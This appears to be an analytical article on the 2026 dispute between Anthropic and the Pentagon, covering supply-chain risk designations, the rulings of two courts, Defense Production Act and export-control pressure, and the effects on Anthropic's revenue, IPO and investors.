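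### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

In December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, began exchanging draft terms for putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The private talks stayed respectful, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, even though the two sides could not agree on limits for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting that month that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Allowing exceptions by phone is less restrictive than a flat ban, but an officer would understandably not want to depend on someone at Anthropic answering during an attack.

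A dispute over an overseas operation made matters worse. An Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, commented to a software vendor on the military's use of Claude in the operation, and Michael took this as questioning whether the use was proper. Press reports in February linked the episode to the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has shown whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or the ethics of the mission. The government identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

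Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use, while invoking the Act implied that the Pentagon could not do without it.

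Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and others that relied on it had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to both the Pentagon and Anthropic, to choose between them.

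Many agencies acted before any legal paperwork existed. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the State Department told staff to remove Anthropic from its contracts. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The Pentagon wrote its formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael produced on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each invoking a different statute, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's account of the dispute. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "we are very close here". No agreement followed, and the Pentagon soon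 ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

### What the two statutes allow

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, arose from concern in Congress in 2010 that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. A typical target of the law would be a network switch in which a foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology.

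| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
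| Steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials and explain to Congress which milder measures the department considered | Notify the supplier and let it respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies doing so afterwards |
| What the Pentagon can forbid | The supplier's products in national-security systems and in items bought for them | Its own contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier to do its work |
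| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither law clearly covers a contractor's other business with the same supplier. An aircraft manufacturer might use Claude to answer airlines' questions about passenger jets. The help desk is not a national-security system, so section 3252 does not cover it. It also does no work for the Pentagon, so it is not one of the subcontracts that section 4713 lets an agency forbid. In court the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity".

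According to Wiley Connect, government lawyers also assured the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They said that under section 3252 a contractor could even use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a national-security system. These assurances covered only section 3252. Under section 4713, it is unclear whether a contractor whose engineer drafts military software with Claude is using Anthropic to perform Pentagon work or just using a tool, like a word processor. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by writing a ban into the contract.

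Contractors may decide to avoid Claude altogether. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's order quietly by giving future contracts to companies that complied. After the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping Claude may be sensible for a company that earns billions from the Pentagon and could switch to another model in a few weeks, even if the order has no legal basis.

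### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin of the California district court blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. GSA made Claude available to agencies again on 3 April. On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused the statute. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers and some claims against agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none.

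The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under section 4713, which the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It called the financial harm to one company "relatively contained" and did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, were in the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented.

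#### Can an honest supplier be a supply-chain risk?

Katsas and Rao held that a supplier's motives do not matter under section 4713. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, they defined "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to allow. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused some from government users. By those definitions, Anthropic had manipulated its product in a way that could deny the Pentagon use of it, even though it did so openly and for reasons it considered good.

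Henderson read the same words as describing treachery. She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that an American company openly defending its contract terms was not such an actor. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce terms the department considers too restrictive immediately becomes a risk.

The text gives some support to both a broad and a narrow reading. "Any person" is broader than "adversary", and "maliciously" applies only to adding unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress knew how to require malice when it wanted to. But judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, so it more naturally means other hostile acts than a safety feature the supplier has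 publicly disclosed. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that statements made in Congress also support the narrower reading.

Lin had an easier question because section 3252 requires an "adversary". Lin held that the section covers hidden acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn in negotiations.

The Pentagon's factual case also changed during the California litigation. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Updating a model means replacing all of it, and the Pentagon tests the replacement first. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It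 also conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The majority in Washington was more concerned with refusals trained into the model, which do not depend on remote access. A buyer has good reason to worry about those. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But there was little evidence that the problem was serious in practice. The CDC's trouble with refusals, for example, involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

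Every frontier model refuses some requests and sometimes behaves unpredictably. OpenAI's classifiers, for example, could also "deny" the Pentagon a use in the dictionary sense. OpenAI is in less danger because it accepted the Pentagon's terms, but that makes the designation depend more on whether the Pentagon is satisfied with a supplier than on how the supplier's technology works. The remaining safeguard is the requirement that exclusion be necessary, which is weak protection if judges defer heavily to the department on national security, as the majority did.

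Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and only Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed one for the government. After Lin's August judgment, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This operational concern is a strong reason to choose a different supplier, but a weaker reason to put the company in a legal category designed for saboteurs.

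#### Did the government punish Anthropic for speaking?

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety, but they disagreed about whether those arguments caused the government's actions. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding. The Pentagon still signed the July 2025 agreement with Anthropic and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay of January 2026. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's complaints about "virtue-signaling" because the post containing them was mostly about access to Claude.

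Lin relied on what officials wrote. In his memorandum, Michael attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is a complaint about speech. Lin also noted that Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute became public, although Anthropic had insisted on similar limits for two years without anyone calling it a security risk.

The judges also assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Katsas asked whether Anthropic had proved that its speech caused the exclusion. When motives are mixed, as they probably were here, that difference can decide the case.

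The order of events does not show whether the government was retaliating for criticism or responding to a contract dispute, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both rejected the contract term and criticised the government's position. The breadth of the response is better evidence. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why the federal housing-finance regulator had to stop as well, or why a contractor could not buy Claude for unrelated work. Lin ruled on those broad orders, and the finding of retaliation is convincing for them. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, for which the contract dispute is a much more plausible explanation.

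#### Was it enough to tell Anthropic afterwards?

The government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before barring it from competing for federal work. Anthropic learned of the designation only after Hegseth had signed it. The D.C. Circuit accepted the late notice because the Pentagon promptly explained the decision and then let Anthropic contest it. Anthropic received the result of the department's reconsideration in early June, and the exclusion remained in place.

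Lin found nothing urgent enough to justify delaying notice to Anthropic. The government could point to the war with Iran, which began the day after the two social media posts. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, but that is understandable even in an emergency, since removing a working system during a war could itself be dangerous. It is much harder to reconcile an emergency with Michael's email after the designation, in which he was still trying to close a deal. Earlier notice might also have improved the decision, because Anthropic could have explained in a short letter that it had no way to switch Claude off.

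Lin had gained support from the D.C. Circuit a week before giving judgment. That court held that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and shown it the unclassified evidence before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases, but it is still odd that the D.C. Circuit demanded more warning for Hesai than for an American company with a Top Secret clearance.

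Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that section 3252 and its regulations require. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures in his letters to Congress. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, a role that gave him an interest in finding the company dangerous.

### How both rulings can stand

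The two courts ruled on separate designations under separate statutes, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under section 4713. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* noted in the spring that this partly explained why the courts' early orders differed. Lin could not cancel the section 4713 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit's decision did not revive the orders that Lin had blocked.

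The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic. Most civilian agencies cannot use Trump's order as grounds for dropping Claude, though they can still choose another model for ordinary reasons.

The government's conduct has been less consistent than the rulings. In April, Anthropic offered agencies early access to Mythos, a new model it was using for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the department that had called Anthropic's products a significant risk, began deploying Mythos around the time the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion.

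The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile than the orders, because both courts were interpreting the same few days of emails and posts. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow that decision. If the two circuits disagree about what the First Amendment and due process require in a dispute like this one, only the Supreme Court can settle it.

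Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are limited evidence, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's judgment make this case a stronger candidate than most.

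### Making a company sell

In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the developer supply the government, the opposite of excluding it. The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. Trump used it in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators.

The Pentagon already had Claude, so it would have used the Defense Production Act to change the terms of a sale. Commerce Department regulations under the act let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The government could have replied that the exception covers ordinary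 commercial matters such as price and payment, and that a supplier cannot use it to choose which military operations to support. The government never carried out its threat to use the act, so no court has had to decide the question.

The content of the government's demand also matters. Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon were contractual, so dropping them would have required no technical work, whereas retraining Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have required Anthropic's engineers. The nearest precedent is from 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order under a different law requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI found another way into the phone before an appeals court could rule. It is therefore still unsettled whether the government can make a company's engineers build something they object to.

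The government's threat to use the act hurt its case in California. Lin reasoned that officials willing to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military could hardly have believed it was about to sabotage the military's systems.

The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required companies training the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The requirement applied whether or not a company sold to the Pentagon. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

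### Stopping a release

Excluding Anthropic from government work does not legally restrict its commercial customers, but export controls can make a model unavailable to everyone. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

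The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in the United States. An online service rarely knows its users' nationalities, and AI companies employ many foreigners. Anthropic could not easily limit the models to Americans, so the order took the models off the American market too.

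The order came while the dispute with the Pentagon was still in court, so it may have been another punishment, but the timing alone is weak evidence. Relations with other parts of the government had improved by then, and senior White House officials had met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Mythos. The government had also considered controlling models well before the dispute. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

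An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department had just shown that it could force a model off the market. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

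"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers, though two cases in one summer do not show how the government will treat every release. A developer can still legally publish a model without asking, and officials would then have to decide whether to act and defend that decision in court. But most companies would probably rather wait a month than risk losing a flagship product for three weeks.

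An informal system may also protect developers less than a licensing law, which would normally set out criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the safeguards that Amodei wants for any government power to block models.

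### Developers that never sold to the military

A developer could try to avoid all this by staying out of defence work. The table shows how much that would protect an American company with no military sales.

| Power | Does it reach such a company? | What the company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain exclusion | Partly, if contractors use its models in Pentagon work | Future defence sales and some sales through contractors |
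| Presidential order to agencies | Only if civilian agencies are customers | Federal sales |
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Its choice of customers and perhaps of terms |
| Export controls | Yes | Foreign users, and possibly a whole product |
| Pre-release access | Yes, if its models are advanced enough | Time, and some control over the release |

The powers that could most damage a commercial business thus do not depend on a defence contract, and a developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms remains subject to them. OpenAI accepted those terms in February, and a few months later the government still asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

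Staying out of defence offers a developer some practical protection against compulsion. The government could demand unrestricted use of Claude in February because the model was already running on classified networks and officers relied on it. A developer with no security clearance and no version for those networks would have little that the Pentagon could use straight away. Publishing a model's weights also offers some protection, because nobody can recall them. But the developer also loses control of the model, and the government could still try to stop it from publishing the next one.

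## How does a national-security stance change what investors expect?

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. In May 2026, less than three months after the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, investors bought shares at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*. The contract's maximum value is about 0.02% of that, so investors have more reason to care how a developer's position on defence work affects the rest of its business than how much the work itself pays.

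Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Anthropic separately earns income from defence contractors, and could lose that income if they dropped Claude to protect their Pentagon contracts.

Official retaliation can also reach sales that have nothing to do with defence. The export order of June 2026, whatever its motive, shows how much revenue an official action can affect. It took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 19 days. At that quarter's average pace, Anthropic's total sales over 19 days were about $2.4 billion. If a tenth of those sales depended on the two models and customers did not switch to an older Claude, the order cost Anthropic about $240 million in lost sales, more than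 the Pentagon agreement's ceiling.

A dispute with the government may also change how other buyers see a company. A bank with no military business might hesitate to build its systems on a model that the government could restrict, while another customer might trust the company more for refusing the government.

Access to capital is also at stake, because developers pay for chips and data centres long before customers pay them. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court in March that the company had raised more than $60 billion from investors but had made just over $5 billion in revenue since it began selling its products. In that declaration, which the Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes at length, Rao described a feedback loop in which investors leave companies that are losing customers, and customers avoid companies that seem to be struggling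 for money.

A small risk of government retaliation can outweigh the income from defence work. In a hypothetical case where investors see a 5% chance that retaliation will permanently destroy a fifth of a company's value, the expected loss is 1%. For a $965 billion company, this is almost $10 billion, or nearly 50 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. A developer could therefore have a good financial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms even if the contract paid nothing. But accepting them gives only partial protection, as the limits on GPT-5.6's release showed.

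### What Anthropic told investors

A risk factor is a warning in an S-1 filing about something that could harm the company's business or the value of its shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of these warnings in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. They range from ordinary competition to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan lists both the company's fight with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation under political risks.

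Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the president's order to federal agencies and the supply-chain designation, according to Business Standard. It expected that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ended. Customers might delay or decide against buying its products, or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

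The request for extra protection could be the hardest of these for investors to notice. A bank might sign up for Claude only if it can cancel without penalty should the government restrict the model. Anthropic would keep the customer and record the revenue, but it would take on a risk the bank used to bear. Its sales would look healthy until another order like June's, when many customers could leave at once.

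The political warnings go beyond the Pentagon. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's concern that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic might face investigations, or enforcement that similar competitors would not. Officials might treat it worse in government contracts or visa decisions for its staff, which matters in an industry that employs many foreign researchers. Anthropic also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny.

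Selective enforcement would be hard to prove. An agency can nearly always give an ordinary reason for a slow visa or a long merger review, and an investor would have to compare many companies to see a pattern. The February posts by Trump and Hegseth were unusual because the officials announced their reasons publicly, which later helped Anthropic in court.

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that it could face a backlash from Trump. It also told them that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to keep doing both despite the risk. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's summary that the company "has no plans of changing its behavior".

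### How much a risk factor proves

Lawyers write risk factors largely to limit liability. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the S-1 left out something important, so a company has good reason to mention every danger its lawyers can think of. Because risk factors usually include no probability and often no estimate of cost, an investor can't tell from a warning about the Pentagon whether the chance of serious harm is 1% or 40%. Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts of the filing closely, describes S-1s as mostly repetitive boilerplate, though with parts that still matter.

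Statements of fact in a risk factor, such as the one about the Federal Trade Commission inquiry, are much better evidence than the predictions, because a company can also be sued for misstating facts. Even the word "may" is some evidence, because in 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already happened. So when Anthropic wrote in October that it "may experience" material losses, its lawyers probably did not think it had clearly suffered them yet. But they could reasonably have considered a loss of $300 million immaterial, since it would have been about 1% of the year's revenue to that point.

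SpaceX, which went public earlier in 2026 and has the government as a large customer, gave investors a warning that most government contractors could give. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX called good relationships with US agencies crucial to its business and said that if they worsened, it could lose existing work and find it harder to win more. Anthropic earns very little from the government directly, but it gave the less usual warning that officials' attitudes might hurt its dealings with commercial customers.

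OpenAI's warnings are not available for comparison. It had filed a draft S-1 confidentially by the summer, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that files confidentially must publish its filing and earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it pitches its shares. PitchBook expected bad news in Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus to affect how investors saw the other company. If so, Anthropic's disclosures about government action could also lower what investors will pay for OpenAI, even though OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

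### The predictions of March 2026

Axios published *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* within days of the February announcements. The $60 billion is what Anthropic had raised from more than 200 investors, about half of it in the previous month. It is not a forecast of lost revenue or of investors' likely losses. Investors would lose all of it only if the company became worthless. The figure is also too low as a measure of what they had at stake, because the February funding round had valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

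The fear behind the headline was more reasonable than the number. Axios noted that Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic and also does business with the military, so Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, read literally, would have cut off a supplier that Anthropic could hardly survive without. It added that, except in biotechnology, venture capitalists used to avoid start-ups that dealt closely with government because politics and procurement were too unpredictable.

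Rao and two other Anthropic executives gave the court more specific estimates. Thiyagu Ramasamy runs the company's public-sector business, and Paul Smith is its chief commercial officer. Most of the figures below come from The Standard's summary of the three executives' declarations. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of continuing contracts and subscriptions.

| Executive | Estimate | What it covers |
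|---|---|---|
| Rao | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk | Customers stop using Claude only in Pentagon work |
| Rao | A 50–100% fall in revenue from defence contractors and similar companies | These customers decide that any dealings with Anthropic are unsafe |
| Rao | "Multiple billions" off 2026 revenue | The whole business, adjusted for how many customers would react that strongly |
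| Ramasamy | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue | Existing and expected Pentagon contracts |
| Ramasamy | More than $500 million in expected annual recurring revenue could shrink or disappear | The public sector, if defence contractors cut ties |
| Smith | More than $100 million in expected sales lost | A partner that switched to another model for work at the Food and Drug Administration |
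| Smith | About $180 million in negotiations disrupted | Financial institutions |

Smith also said that one customer had paused a $15 million contract and that a financial-technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. The financial-technology company said the "situation" with the Pentagon had made it unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude. Its contract is small, but the cut is some of the best evidence in the declarations because a commercial buyer gave the dispute as its reason for spending less.

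The individual cases in Smith's account add up to about $300 million, much of it business Anthropic had hoped to win rather than existing revenue. The "multiple billions" came from Rao's team, which estimated how thousands of other customers might interpret the government's actions. That was a sensible approach less than two weeks after Hegseth's announcement, but the result depended heavily on how frightened the team thought customers would be. Smith said that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with "deep fear, confusion and doubt", but worried customers don't always cancel their contracts.

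Anthropic had sounded much calmer a few days earlier, on 5 March, when Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. This is compatible with Rao's warning, since Amodei was describing what the designation legally covered and Rao what customers might do out of caution. But Amodei had an obvious reason to reassure customers, and Rao had one to emphasise the damage, because a company seeking an urgent court order has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious harm.

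### Revenue after the designation

Anthropic's revenue grew enormously in the months that followed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports the first-quarter figure below, and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports the later ones.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Main events in the dispute and export controls |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $4.8 billion | Designation on 3 March; a court blocks the broad orders on 26 March |
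| April to June | $11.6 billion | The Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude continues; the export order begins on 12 June |
| July to September | $17 billion | The two models return on 1 July; an appeals court upholds the exclusion on 25 September |

(The third-quarter figure is slightly above the $16.8 billion reported before Anthropic amended its filing.)

Other evidence suggests that ordinary American businesses did not leave in large numbers. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp issues company payment cards, so it can see which AI products its clients pay for. Those clients may not be representative of the large banks and defence contractors that Rao was most worried about.

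The dispute may still have cost Anthropic money. The loss is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned without the dispute, and nobody can observe the second figure. If Anthropic would otherwise have taken in $36 billion in the first nine months of the year, instead of the actual $33 billion, it lost about $3 billion in revenue, which fits Rao's "multiple billions". Even with a loss that large, revenue would have grown almost as fast as it would have without the dispute.

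We also cannot judge Rao's forecast from the results, because it assumed the government's actions would remain in force, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the broadest of them after about four weeks. Many customers who might have left in April no longer had the same reason to. The court's August findings still included a heading stating that the actions "threaten to cripple Anthropic", but that describes what could happen if they took effect, not what had happened by then.

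The lost revenue could also be smaller than the value of the contracts that fell through. Anthropic was buying expensive short-term computing power during the summer, which suggests that demand exceeded the capacity it had already arranged. A developer with too little capacity can sell other customers the computing power that a lost customer would have used. It would then lose some future business and perhaps a better price, but little revenue that quarter.

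Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In dollars, the quarterly increase fell from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The dispute could have contributed, but there are several other explanations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz points to disappointing Claude models, a strong competitor from OpenAI and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic's Fable model retained their data. Some observers also think businesses use AI less over the summer.

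Anthropic's operating result shows no clear sign of the dispute either. It went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change mainly to the short-term computing power, and also recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

The prediction about capital has been the least accurate so far. Rao warned that nervous investors could leave Anthropic unable to train its next models. Instead, Anthropic raised about $41 billion in its May round from investors including Amazon and the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Like the revenue forecast, Rao's warning assumed that the government's actions would stand, but by May investors knew that a court had blocked the broadest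 ones. Anthropic still needs investors' confidence, because it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure.

### The share sale

Two days before trading began, Anthropic and its existing stockholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with about 801 million coming from Anthropic, according to the company's *S-1/A-3* (2026). The final offering was 980 million shares at $83, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised about $81 billion. The shares rose 17% on 19 November, the first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

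Trading has since been volatile. The shares fell below $83 within a week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026). By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026).

Investors were willing to buy despite the dispute, but the share price can't be used to measure how much it worried them, because expectations about computing costs, competing models and future revenue also affect the price. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. If fear of the government had reduced that by 2%, or about $30 billion, nobody could have detected the effect in a share price that moved by tens of per cent in two weeks.

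Sudden news about the dispute alone would be a cleaner test, and the D.C. Circuit's answer to Anthropic's rehearing request could provide it. If Anthropic's shares barely moved after a clear win or loss, investors probably either expected the result or cared little about Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon. The earlier rulings cannot be used as tests because Anthropic had no public share price at the time.

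Some analysts thought the risk deserved a larger discount. Roytburg, writing during the June export order, questioned whether Anthropic's valuation near $1 trillion fully reflected the government's power to switch off its main product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that Anthropic hurt itself most by fighting the government. He predicted the two sides would make up within 48 hours and "then in six weeks it'll happen again". He also thought the order would make OpenAI more cautious about releasing models, which suggests that part of the discount should apply to every frontier developer.

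Some investors might also pay less for Anthropic's shares because, as a public benefit corporation, it must consider more than shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised this possibility in June and suggested that the Pentagon dispute had arguably drawn attention to this duty again. Refusing a $200 million agreement costs shareholders very little, but it shows that management will turn down money on principle, and next time the sum could be much larger. Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite lesson from the S-1, where he thinks Anthropic presents itself as a fairly normal company and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

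### Investors with other commitments

Investment funds with ethical rules commonly exclude any company that makes cluster bombs or similar weapons, and any that earns more than a set share of its revenue, often 5% or 10%, from conventional arms. Anthropic would easily pass a revenue test, since all its government contracts together bring in less than 1% of its revenue and most of what it sells to the Pentagon would not count as a weapon. These rules suit arms manufacturers much better than general-purpose software, because a fund could exclude a small company that makes rifle sights but keep a very large one whose model helps choose targets.

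Stricter ethical rules would be costly for a large fund. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended ethical divestments by the country's sovereign wealth fund while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its biggest technology holdings. A fund that tracks the market would also find it hard to exclude Alphabet, Microsoft and now Anthropic. Ethical exclusions are therefore unlikely to put much pressure on the largest developers unless the rules start to cover how the military uses a product.

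Values-led investors supported Anthropic in court, and its refusal may have been part of the company's appeal to them. Such investors might object if it dropped its two limits to win back the Pentagon, but their support does not show how much return they would give up, or whether they own enough shares to affect the price.

Backers that do defence work themselves have the largest conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. They also share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Microsoft and Oracle, and all four are on the Pentagon's May list for classified AI. Google would therefore have faced the same choice as Amazon if Hegseth's February order had taken full effect.

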